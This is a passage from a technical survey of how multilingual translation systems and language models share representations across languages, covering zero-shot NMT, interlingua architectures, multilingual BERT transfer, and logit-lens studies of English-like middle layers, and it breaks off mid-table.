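By 2019, zero-shot translation was still typically 2 to 10 BLEU points behind pivoting. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained a transformer on English–French and English–German and tested it on German to French. Only 60% of the output was in French. Another 25% was in German, because the system had copied the source, and 14% was in English. The system scored 17.0 BLEU, compared with 26.3 when pivoting through English.

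During training, the system had translated German only into English, so the marker on a German sentence had never affected the output. When Arivazhagan and colleagues scored only the sentences that came out in the right language, the gap to pivoting shrank to 0.5 points in one direction and 2.7 in the other. Most of the deficit therefore came from choosing the wrong language, and the rest from poorer translation.

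To reduce both, they added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = CE + λΩ.

CE is the ordinary translation error, Ω measures the distance between the encoder's outputs for a sentence and its English translation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the simpler version, Ω falls as the cosine between the two sentence vectors rises. With this version, German to French reached 25.9 and French to German 20.2, about level with pivoting, and scores in the trained directions did not fall. Randomly switching off more of the network's units during training, a cruder remedy, raised German to French to 21.6 but lowered scores in the trained directions by 2.5 to 3 points.

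This is stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and transfer, because the researchers increased alignment themselves and zero-shot translation improved. However, the penalty aligned every language with English, which Arivazhagan and colleagues describe as an implicit pivot. The languages share the resulting code, but there is no reason to expect it to be language-neutral when it was built around English.

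Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, concentrated on the choice of language. They treated a translation as the product of two factors, its language z and its meaning s. Ideally, the marker determines z and the source sentence determines s. But if Spanish sentences always become English in training, a system can just as easily infer z from the source language i. Gu and colleagues estimated this dependence with mutual information, which is based on

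log [p(i, z) / (p(i) p(z))]

and is zero when i and z are independent. In a run with large training batches, the dependence grew as training continued and zero-shot scores fell. In one Russian-to-Chinese example, the early output was Chinese, English words then began to appear, and eventually the whole sentence was English.

One of their remedies was to train the decoder first with the encoder's output replaced by zeros, so that only the marker could indicate the language. The other was back-translation, in which a model generates artificial sentence pairs for the missing directions and the system trains on those too. These are the average scores on the untrained directions:

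| | European Parliament (German, Spanish, French) | United Nations (Arabic, Russian, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.4 | 15.0 |
| Decoder pre-training | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| Back-translation | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Two steps through English | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Real examples of every pair | 34.4 | 36.8 |

Decoder pre-training doubled the score on the UN languages without additional data. This suggests that the encoder's output already contained much of the information required for translation, but the decoder was generating text in the wrong language.

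The same problem may explain why Google's four-direction model scored three points higher than its two-direction model, a gain Johnson and colleagues attributed to an interlingua. The two-direction model translated only Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, so the target-language marker was redundant. The four-direction model could translate English into either Spanish or Portuguese, so it had to use the marker to tell which.

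Gu and colleagues also trained a system on only Spanish–English and French–German, two pairs with no language in common. It scored 27.5 from Spanish into French, or 37.1 with decoder pre-training, compared with 42.0 for a system trained on every pair. Its training gave it no route from Spanish to French through English or any other language, so ordinary pivoting cannot explain these scores. But there are simpler explanations than a general interlingua. All four languages are related and share word fragments, and the European Parliament data contains many of the same sentences in several languages.

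### Language families inside the encoder

These experiments involved a handful of languages. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) studied a Google system trained on 25 billion sentence pairs to translate between English and 102 other languages. It used SVCCA to compare the languages' average sentence vectors.

Languages clustered by family, and within families by branch. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even at the input, despite being written in different scripts (Cyrillic and Latin). By the top of the encoder they were almost indistinguishable. In translation into English, the source languages became more similar with each layer but still overlapped only partly at the top. Because SVCCA ignores linear transformations, it may overstate how much of this similarity the decoder could use.

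When English was the source, the encoder represented the same sentence differently depending on the target language. This encoder, unlike a classical analysis module, receives the target-language marker along with the sentence, and some of the generation apparently begins there.

Kudugunta and colleagues then trained the system further on one language at a time. Representations changed least for languages with plentiful data and for relatives of the language being trained on. Translation quality fell most for the languages whose representations changed most. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that early studies of this kind mostly looked at representations in isolation and did not quantify the effects for each language.

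### Interlinguas built into the network

Other groups built a shared representation into the architecture. Schwenk and Douze (2017), in *Learning Joint Multilingual Sentence Representations with Neural Machine Translation*, describe fixed-size sentence vectors as a "continuous space interlingua". Fixed-size vectors make sentences easy to compare across languages, but translation from them gets much worse as sentences grow longer. *Multilingual NMT with a language-independent attention bridge* (2018) instead connects separate encoders and decoders through a shared attention layer.

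In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) also gave each language its own encoder and decoder. A shared layer between them converted every sentence into exactly 50 vectors, which were the decoders' only access to the source sentence.

Even this bottleneck didn't guarantee a common code. At first the team trained the system only on translation into and out of English, and zero-shot translation between French and Russian scored below 1 BLEU. The French encoder had been trained only with the English decoder, and the Russian decoder only with the English encoder, so nothing had forced French and English sentences to be represented the same way in the common layer. The team therefore added a copying task, in which the system "translated" each language into itself.

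| | French to Russian | Spanish to Chinese | Spanish to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's design, zero-shot | 8.77 | 8.62 | 15.04 |
| Lu and colleagues, zero-shot | 18.24 | 17.66 | 30.08 |
| Two steps through English | 20.87 | 26.03 | 31.84 |
| Direct training on the pair | 28.29 | 32.36 | 41.38 |

Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate positive from negative English Yelp reviews, using the common layer's vectors. It correctly classified 89.2% of German reviews and 91.1% of French ones. These scores are not strong evidence of transfer, because always answering "positive" would have scored 86.7% on the German reviews and 88.5% on the French ones.

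With the shared layer, English to French and English to Czech each scored about one BLEU point lower than with separate systems for each pair, while Finnish gained 1.8 points in each direction. Lu and colleagues suspected that the losses came from their training schedule, which gave every pair equal time regardless of how much data it had. *Towards Interlingua Neural Machine Translation* (2019) penalised distance between the languages' representations, and its model likewise beat single-pair systems only when data was scarce.

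*Improving Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation on Language-specific Encoders-Decoders* (2021) reports that zero-shot translation lost up to 18.2 BLEU points without shared encoder layers. But the languages that most needed help often had too little data for zero-shot translation to work. *A Brief Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes it as rather infeasible for most Indian languages, which had fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs each.

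### The interlingua hypothesis

Large language models translate well, although they learn mainly from ordinary text and have no layer designed as an interlingua. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they translate through a shared space that they also use for tasks in a single language. On this view, the earlier layers turn the source sentence into abstract features, and the later layers generate the target sentence from them. The model has to be able to read one language and write the other, but it needs no machinery specific to that pair.

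If so, a model's competence in each language separately should predict how well it translates between them. Brinton and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters, using all pairs of 18 languages. For a competence score m, they fitted

BLEU(S, T) = β₀ + β₁ m(S) + β₂ m(T),

where S is the source language and T the target. They then added an interaction term, β₃ m(S) m(T), to see whether the combination mattered beyond the two separate scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in BLEU that each formula explains.

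| Competence score | Llama | Llama, with interaction | Aya | Aya, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU (exam-style questions) | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| MultiBLiMP (preference for grammatical sentences) | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Perplexity (how well the model predicts text) | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The interaction term added almost nothing. A second statistical model replaced the competence scores with one number for each source language and one for each target language, fitted directly to the BLEU scores. It explained 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya. The target language mattered much more than the source.

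### Other mechanisms that would look additive

Brinton and colleagues take the missing interaction as evidence for an interlingua, but a model that pivoted through English would show much the same pattern. Its score would depend on how well it turned the source into English and the English into the target. Suppose it preserves 90% of the content of Spanish sentences and 80% of Hindi ones, and then renders 50% of what it has correctly in French and 40% in Turkish. Multiplying the two steps gives these percentages:

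| | into French | into Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| from Spanish | 45 | 36 |
| from Hindi | 40 | 32 |

An additive formula fitted to the other three cells predicts 40 + 36 − 45 = 31 for Hindi to Turkish, instead of 32. An interaction this small would be hard to detect in BLEU scores. Pivoting through English is plausible, since *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model translated the word "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, its middle layers were closest to English.

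A model with a separate circuit for every language pair could also look additive if each circuit's quality depended on how much text the model had seen in the two languages. GlobalMMLU may well be a proxy for that amount, since Brinton and colleagues note that scores on its subject areas largely track how well resourced a language is. Perplexity and grammar scores are closer to measuring the ability to read and write a language, as described in the hypothesis, but they predict translation much less well. This evidence isn't decisive, because the grammar scores are near their ceiling for many languages and perplexity per token depends on how the tokenizer splits each language.

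The interaction term is also poorly suited to finding mechanisms specific to a language pair. If Portuguese and Polish had the same GlobalMMLU score, the term would be the same for Spanish–Portuguese and Spanish–Polish, even if the model had a dedicated circuit for Spanish–Portuguese. A better test would be whether the model translates between related languages better than their separate scores predict. The fit with one number per language leaves 7% of the variation unexplained for Llama and 12% for Aya, which leaves some room for such effects. Part of that close fit also comes from the metric, because BLEU is higher in some target languages than in others for translations of equal quality.

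The additive pattern counts against a model that depends heavily on training on each language pair. Google's 2016 design had this dependence, with its Portuguese-to-Spanish score rising from 24.75 without examples of the pair to 31.77 after training on a small number of them.

### The same attention heads in 56 directions

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. To find the heads that matter for translation, Brinton and colleagues took a correct translation r and compared its probability after the matching source sentence with its probability after a different one:

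M = log P(r | matching source) − log P(r | different source).

They then estimated how much M would change if a head's output were replaced with its output from the run with the wrong source, a form of activation patching. Because rerunning the model for every head would take too long, they approximated the effect as the gradient of M with respect to the head's output, multiplied by the difference between the two outputs. They did this for all 56 directions among eight languages, including Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew.

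The same few attention heads ranked among the strongest in nearly every translation direction. Of Llama's ten strongest heads, nine were among the top 30 in all 56 directions, and the tenth was in 55 of them. All ten were in layers 13 and 14. Their effects were about five times as large as in a control where neither source sentence matched the translation.

The team then replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads for each target language with their averages. BLEU fell in all eight target languages, about twice as much as when they replaced the outputs of random heads in the same layers. The model also became worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, again more than with random heads. The evidence that these heads are reused for grammar is weak. Llama's preference for grammatical sentences fell by 0.092, against 0.069 with random heads, and in Aya, replacing the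 outputs of random heads reduced it more.

Since only the source sentence changed between the two runs, these heads must affect how the model uses the sentence's content. But a head could pass on a French-specific vector in one translation direction and a Hindi-specific vector in another, so its importance in both doesn't show that the vectors share a code.

Shared heads can also encode the task instead of the content. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models five example translations, then corrupted the examples by either putting the translations into various other languages or replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They restored the heads' normal outputs to see which ones repaired the damage. One small set of heads mattered for choosing the language, and another, mostly separate set mattered for keeping the meaning. This resembles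 the division into z and s that Gu and colleagues proposed seven years earlier.

Lasnier and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over many prompts, then added the resulting vectors back while the model processed a sentence with no instructions. Using about 1% of the heads from each set, the model translated about as well as it did with instructions. The meaning-preserving vectors from one translation direction also worked in others, except for languages the model handles badly, such as Wolof. An average over many sentences can't contain the content of a particular sentence, so these vectors act more like an instruction to translate. All 20 directions in the study had English on one side, so the results can't rule out that the model pivots through English.

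### Learning Xhosa without translations

If translation mostly requires competence in each language, training on more text in a language the model handles poorly should improve translation even without parallel text. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a language of southern Africa. They trained Llama 3.1 and a smaller model, TinyAya, on 100 million tokens of either parallel Xhosa–English text or unaligned text (80% Xhosa, the rest English, French and German).

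| | Before | Unaligned text | Parallel text | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| TinyAya, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
| Llama, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| TinyAya, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

This is the best evidence of the three, because a circuit that could improve only through training on Xhosa translation would have gained little from unaligned text. However, the result mainly concerns translation from Xhosa, since every score for translation into Xhosa remained below 5.

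The comparison also favours unaligned text. Only that condition included French and German, which help a model retain what it already knows. In Llama, parallel training lowered the French-to-English score from 43.27 to 38.87, while unaligned training lowered it only to 42.28. Parallel training might have done better on Xhosa too if it had included French and German. Training Llama on unaligned German text instead still raised the Xhosa-to-English score by 2.3 points, although Thai text had no such effect. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with learning Xhosa.

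Pivoting through English would also produce these gains, since its first step is translating Xhosa into English. Distinguishing the two explanations would require gains in translation between Xhosa and a language other than English, and evidence that those gains don't depend on English-like states in the middle layers.

The hypothesis concerns models that have finished pre-training. Brinton and colleagues accept that parallel text may be necessary during pre-training for the shared representations to form. In the version for the October 2026 EMNLP conference, they claim only that an interlingua accounts for much of a model's translation ability. They expect it to coexist with translation-specific mechanisms, and cite earlier work that found components specialised in translating single words.

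## Transfer in models trained without translated text

Parallel text may help a model form shared representations, but it isn't necessary. Even two separate models, one trained on English and one on Spanish, arrange their words in similar ways. Researchers first noticed this in word vectors, several years before multilingual BERT.

### Rotating one vocabulary onto another

A word-vector model gives each word one fixed vector. Training adjusts the vectors to help predict neighbouring words, which places words with similar contexts, such as "lake" and "river", close together. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) plotted the English words "one" to "five" and the Spanish words *uno* to *cinco* in two dimensions. After they rotated the plots by hand, the two sets had much the same layout. They suggested that the layouts match because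 all languages describe the same world, where cats, for example, are smaller than dogs.

If the layouts match, a single matrix W should convert English vectors into Spanish ones. Mikolov and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent English words, with vectors xᵢ, and the vectors zᵢ of their Spanish translations. They chose the W that minimised

Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − zᵢ‖².

They then applied W to the next 1,000 words and looked up the Spanish vector nearest to each result. With vectors trained on billions of words of news, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation 53% of the time. With vectors trained on much less text, accuracy was 33% for Spanish and 27% for Czech, compared with 13% and 5% for matching words by spelling.

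Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, allowed W only to rotate or reflect the vectors. Such a matrix preserves all distances and angles, so it works only if the two layouts already match. If the columns of X and Y are the vectors of known translation pairs, the best choice is

W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

The team also found W without a dictionary. They trained a second network to distinguish rotated English vectors from Spanish ones, while adjusting W to make this harder. Once the two sets roughly overlapped, the team used pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as the dictionary for the formula. This method found the right Spanish word for an English one 81.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% using a real dictionary of 5,000 words. Accuracy was lower for Russian (44.0%) and Chinese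 (32.5%), and the real dictionary gave better results for both (51.7% and 42.7%).

The match also depends on the training text. Accuracy from English into Italian was 66.2% with vectors trained on Wikipedia but 45.1% with older vectors trained on general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the change in text, probably because Wikipedia uses words in similar combinations in both languages.

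*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the method on languages whose words take many forms. It compared the method with a version that used words spelled identically in both languages as its starting dictionary.

| From English into | No dictionary (%) | Identical words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
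| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

The near-zero scores mostly reflect a failure to find W, since the same vectors scored 28% to 43% when the search started from identical words. Even without that starting point, about one run in ten succeeded for Greek, Finnish and Estonian. But the layouts are never exactly the same. Søgaard and colleagues linked frequent English nouns to their nearest neighbours and did the same for the Spanish translations. The two networks matched in only one of ten samples.

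The same three researchers later concluded that they and others had put too much weight on differences between languages. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, attributed most of the variation to small corpora and short training. Spanish vectors trained on a small amount of text were as hard to align with English as Quechua vectors were. With full data, Basque scored 0.291 lower than Spanish on a scale from 0 to 1. Controlling for factors such as the amount of text, its topics and word endings reduced the gap to 0.129, so differences between the languages probably still matter.

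### Multilingual BERT

Multilingual BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens in Wikipedia articles. Nothing in its training identified an article's language or linked the article to its translation, and researchers did not have to compute W, as they do with word vectors.

In *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, Wu and Dredze (2019) trained multilingual BERT further on labelled English examples of five tasks and tested it on 38 other languages, though no task covered all 38. The table gives scores out of 100 for English and for the languages with the best and worst transfer.

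| Task | English | Best transfer | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into four topics | 94.2 | German, 80.2 | Japanese, 56.5 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 82.1 | Spanish, 74.3 | Swahili, 50.4 |
| Finding names | 92.0 | Dutch, 77.6 | Chinese, 51.9 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 97.1 | Swedish, 91.3 | Persian, 72.8 |
| Identifying grammatical links between words | 81.3 | Italian, 74.4 | Japanese, 15.7 |

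The second task, XNLI, has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33. Transfer scored well above chance even in Swahili, but training in the target language worked better. Machine-translating the English examples into each language and training on the translations raised the average XNLI score from 66.3 to 71.6.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) tested transfer between scripts in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* After training on part-of-speech labels in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, Multilingual BERT labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although its training included no labelled words in Hindi's Devanagari script. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, so this mainly shows transfer across scripts. When the model was trained on English labels instead, its accuracy was 87% in Bulgarian and 49% in Japanese.

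The model also needed pre-training on a language's usual script. In text mixing Hindi and English, it labelled 87% of words correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari but only 50% when it was in Latin letters.

Pires and colleagues thought that word order explained some of the failures. Models trained on languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, averaged 82% accuracy on other languages with that order and 67% on languages that put the verb last, such as Japanese. However, models trained on verb-last languages averaged 64% on both groups, so a shared word order did not always help.

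### Shared words and accidental translations

Pires and colleagues suggested that sharing begins with tokens that occur in every language, such as numbers and web addresses. Each of these tokens has the same input vector in every language, which might draw the words around it into a common space. Consistent with this, Wu and Dredze found that in four of the five tasks, transfer was better for languages that shared more word fragments with English. But such languages also tend to be related to English, which could explain the correlation.

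K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, separated the two explanations by replacing every character in English Wikipedia with one that no other Wikipedia used. The resulting "Fake-English" has the grammar and content of English but shares no word fragments with other languages. They trained small models on one other language plus either English or Fake-English, then tested transfer to that other language on XNLI.

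| | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 72.3 | 60.1 | 66.4 |
| From Fake-English | 70.9 | 59.6 | 65.7 |

Removing all shared fragments lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) gave each language its own vocabulary, and XNLI scores fell by a similar amount, 1.1 points on average. When they instead added shared words by replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations, the Chinese score rose from 68.3 to 72.1. Shared words therefore strengthen transfer, but they don't explain why it occurs.

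Accidental translations are another possible cause. For example, a web page may quote a sentence in French and then translate it into English. Briakou, Cherry and Foster reported in 2023 that the training data for PaLM, a large Google language model, contained over 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. Such text substantially improved translation in smaller models, but the effect shrank as the models grew.

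The Fake-English experiment also provides evidence about accidental translations, although K and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. English quotations in Spanish Wikipedia stay in ordinary letters, so the model never sees them in Fake-English. The conversion to Fake-English also changes any Spanish quotations in English Wikipedia, so they no longer match ordinary Spanish. Neither kind of quotation can link Spanish to Fake-English, yet transfer hardly fell. Accidental translations are therefore not necessary for transfer on XNLI, at least in small models trained on two languages. They may matter more for producing translations.

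### Shared layers and limited capacity

Wu and colleagues next varied how much of the network the languages shared. Their models had eight layers, and they gave each language its own copy of some of the lower ones. These are the XNLI scores after training on English:

| Separate for each language | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
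| Layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Layers 1–6 and the token vectors | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

When the languages shared only the top two layers, transfer to Russian and Chinese fell almost to chance, though some transfer to French remained. Only the shared layers learned the English task, so a model with two of them also had less capacity to learn it, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss.

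Wu and colleagues also found that a linear map can align the states of BERT models trained separately on different languages, so shared layers can't be the whole explanation. As with word vectors, the similar layout of these states comes from the languages and the text. Joint training then aligns the layouts within one network, so the same later layers work for both languages.

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, proposed that BERT becomes multilingual because its capacity is limited. A network with more parameters than it needs can model each language separately, while a smaller one has to reuse parameters. To test this with little compute, they trained tiny BERT models on an easy-to-read English New Testament and a Fake-English copy of it. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy at translating single words and at finding matching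 sentences, each measured at the input and at layer 8.

| Change to the model or text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Much larger network | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| Larger network and separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Different halves of the text for each language | 0.25 |
| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

BERT's position vectors encode where each token is in the sentence, and all languages normally share them. Extra capacity alone reduced the score only modestly, but combining it with separate position vectors for each language nearly eliminated sharing. Capacity seems to matter most when little else leads the model to share representations across languages.

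This is compatible with evidence that larger models transfer better. K and colleagues found that depth and total size were crucial for transfer, and the largest BLOOM model shares more than the smallest. Whether a model's capacity is limited depends on how much data it learns from. Dufter and Schütze's larger network had the dimensions of a standard BERT but learned from just 228,000 words of English and their copy, which it could partly memorise.

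Two newer models of about the same size fit this explanation. According to Holmström and colleagues, BLOOM-560M was trained on 350 billion tokens and Qwen3-0.6B, which shares much more across languages, was trained on about 36 trillion. The models also differ in their languages and design, so this isn't a controlled test.

### Similar structure

If similar layouts make sharing possible, changing the structure of one language should reduce transfer. K and colleagues randomly swapped words within the sentences of both languages during pre-training. With the most swapping, XNLI scores fell from 70.9 to 62.5 in Spanish and from 59.6 to 43.1 in Hindi. When they replaced the target language's text with random words at their usual frequencies, scores fell to between 34 and 36, about chance. The models therefore achieved some transfer when they could learn which words occur together, but not from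 word frequencies alone. Shuffling also makes each language harder to learn, so lost similarity may not explain the whole drop.

Dufter and Schütze's reversed Fake-English avoids this problem. The model predicted hidden words about as well as before, so it had learned both languages, but the sharing disappeared. No two real languages have exactly reversed word order, not even English and Japanese. Their results also show how much similar content helps. In the unchanged setup, both languages had the same text, although matching sentences were not labeled. Giving each language a different half of the text lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.25. This also halved the text available in each language, so some of the drop may come from poorer learning.

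The content of the training text mattered less when there was more data. When Wu and colleagues paired English Wikipedia with general web text in the other language, XNLI scores fell by an average of only 1.4 points.

Artetxe and colleagues tested for common structure more directly in 2020. They trained a transformer on English alone, froze its layers and learned only new token vectors for a second language from untranslated text. Dufter and Schütze summarise the result as showing that transfer required neither a shared vocabulary nor joint pre-training. Layers trained only on English could thus be used for another language. Limited capacity can't explain this, because those layers were never trained to represent a second language.

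These explanations are compatible. Similar structure across languages makes a common code possible, and shared layers with limited capacity make a network more likely to use one. Shared words and translations make the languages easier to match. Holmström and colleagues still describe the causes as debated. Most of these experiments also used small encoders and few languages.

Some newer models can't show whether shared concepts emerge without translated text, because their developers included translations on purpose. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied EuroLLM, a model of European languages with 1.7 billion parameters. They found shared concepts early in its training, which included parallel text from the start. In the last tenth of training, the developers switched from parallel text mostly paired with English to text aligned across several languages.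 Word translation then improved, especially for languages with less data, such as Estonian and Finnish. But the share of high-quality text also rose from 9% to 34.4%, so the new parallel text may not explain all of the improvement.

### Reuse, neutrality and completeness

Transfer is strong evidence that a model reuses what it learned in one language. When multilingual BERT labels Hindi after training on Urdu labels, what it learned about the task must come from Urdu. The Fake-English results rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model relies on familiar word fragments.

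Transfer is much weaker evidence of neutrality. It worked in the frozen-layer experiment even though the second language had to fit a space built entirely from English. Simple classifiers can also identify the input language from multilingual BERT's states, as they can with newer models. Wu and Dredze's classifiers chose among 99 languages and were right about 96% of the time at every layer tested.

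Transfer doesn't establish completeness either, because tasks such as sorting news by topic need only part of the content.

Deleting facts from a model is a more demanding test, because a fact that exists only in a shared space should disappear from every language when it is deleted in one. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tested this with facts about fictional authors. Most deletion methods failed even within English, so their failure in other languages reveals little about sharing. With the most successful method, deletions carried over only partly between languages. The method worked less well for Hindi and Chinese, and deletions tended to carry over better from English to other languages than the reverse.

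## Whether the shared representation is English

Most large language models learn mainly from English text, so the representation their languages share may itself be English, with other languages translated on the way in and out. Researchers have mostly tested this with the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate state as if it were the final one.

### From *fleur* to "flower"

Since the vectors have the same length at every layer, researchers can apply the unembedding at any layer ℓ instead of only after the last:

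p(ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(h(ℓ))),

where h(ℓ) is the state, norm is the final rescaling and U is the unembedding. The resulting probabilities show roughly what the model would write if the remaining layers did nothing.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Meta's Llama-2 models. English made up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese 0.13%. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* and leaves the translation blank. The answer, 花, and its English equivalent, "flower", are each a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary. The smallest model answered correctly, but the lens returned "flower" in intermediate layers.

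The team built such prompts from 139 Chinese words and tracked the probability of the Chinese answer and its English equivalent. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Language the lens favours | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rising to 30% |

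Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. In the first half of the network it is close to its maximum, which is about 15 bits for 32,000 tokens, so the lens gives almost no information there. An entropy of one or two bits corresponds to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

Token energy, E, measures how much of a state the lens can detect. If u_t is the unembedding row for token t, then

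E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens).

An energy of 20% means the typical cosine between the state and a token is a fifth of the typical cosine between two tokens. Most of the state therefore points in directions that have little effect on the lens, even while "flower" is the top result. Later layers can still use what is stored in those directions.

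For this reason, Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" whose concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because English dominated training. On this reading, English is a pivot only in a semantic sense, and the model does not translate into English and then start again from the English word. Token energy alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show what the undetected part of the state contains.

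The detour through English seems smaller when the model's vocabulary has a whole token for the word. When the task was merely to repeat a word, the probability of the English word rose first in French, German and Russian, but in Chinese the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

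### Nouns, verbs and steering vectors

Schut and colleagues disagreed with this reading after studying models that wrote whole sentences. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the beginning of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, and its continuation included *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. The lens returned "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French words appeared, but no English words for *du* and *le*.

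They then had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because it shares no spellings with English. In Dutch, "water" is spelled the same as in English, so the lens can't distinguish the Dutch word from the English one.

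Schut and colleagues found that nouns and verbs appeared in English most often. In Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles rarely did. They concluded that models choose words that carry meaning in a space close to English but handle grammatical words in the language of the text. However, some grammatical words are hard to test this way because, like French *du*, they have no single-word English equivalent.

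The team also tested whether the English-like states affect the output. A steering vector is the difference between two states, such as

v = h(love) − h(hate),

which researchers add to the model's states as it writes to push the text towards a topic. Schut and colleagues computed vectors for 72 words in five languages. They counted a success when the model used the target word in the intended language without lapsing into incoherent or repetitive text. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argued that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work equally well.

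This result shows that states derived from English can control French or Dutch output, but it is weaker evidence that the shared representation is English. A model trained on far more English than other languages probably represents concepts more precisely when processing English, so its English vectors could be less noisy estimates of a language-neutral concept.

### Code, pictures and sounds

English words also turn up when the input isn't in any human language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in a shared space, whatever their form, and that the lens can partly read this space in the model's dominant language. They based the hypothesis on an idea from neuroscience, that a central hub in the brain integrates meaning from areas for sight, hearing and other senses.

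Llama-3's intermediate states were often closest to English words when it processed arithmetic expressions. Across 6,923 commas inside Python lists, the lens applied to Llama-2 favoured "and" in the middle layers, although the code continues with the next list item. Before a function's arguments, the middle layers were usually closer to the name of the argument's role, such as "end", than to the expression in the program.

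The results for pictures and sounds were weaker. When the vision-language model LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the token closest to its internal state was the name of the colour a little over 20% of the time at best. In SALMONN, an audio model, the internal states for a sound clip matched the words of its label better than those of a random label, but the probabilities were tiny.

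Wu and colleagues then intervened with English words:

- In 159 Python calls of the form range(end), they added the difference between the token vectors for "start" and "end" to Llama-2's state at layer 17. Up to 67% of the calls became range(0, end).
- They showed Chameleon, another vision-language model, images containing two colours. They replaced the states for one colour with the token vector for a new colour minus that for the old one. In over 80% of cases at the best layer, the model named the new colour and still identified the untouched one correctly.
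- They pushed SALMONN's states for animal sounds from a mammal's name towards a non-mammal's, or the reverse. The probability that the model called the animal a mammal moved in the expected direction.

The colour experiment is the most convincing, because the second colour controls for the possibility that inserting a word just makes the model more likely to output that word. These interventions show that later layers use the directions associated with English words, even when the input is an image. The team used only English words in the code, image and sound experiments, so words from other languages might also work.

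With text, the team did compare languages. They tried to make Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts more positive or negative, using the words for "good" and "bad" in either English or the language of the text. The table shows the average sentiment score.

| Steering | Spanish text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| Positive, text's own language | 0.175 | 0.153 |
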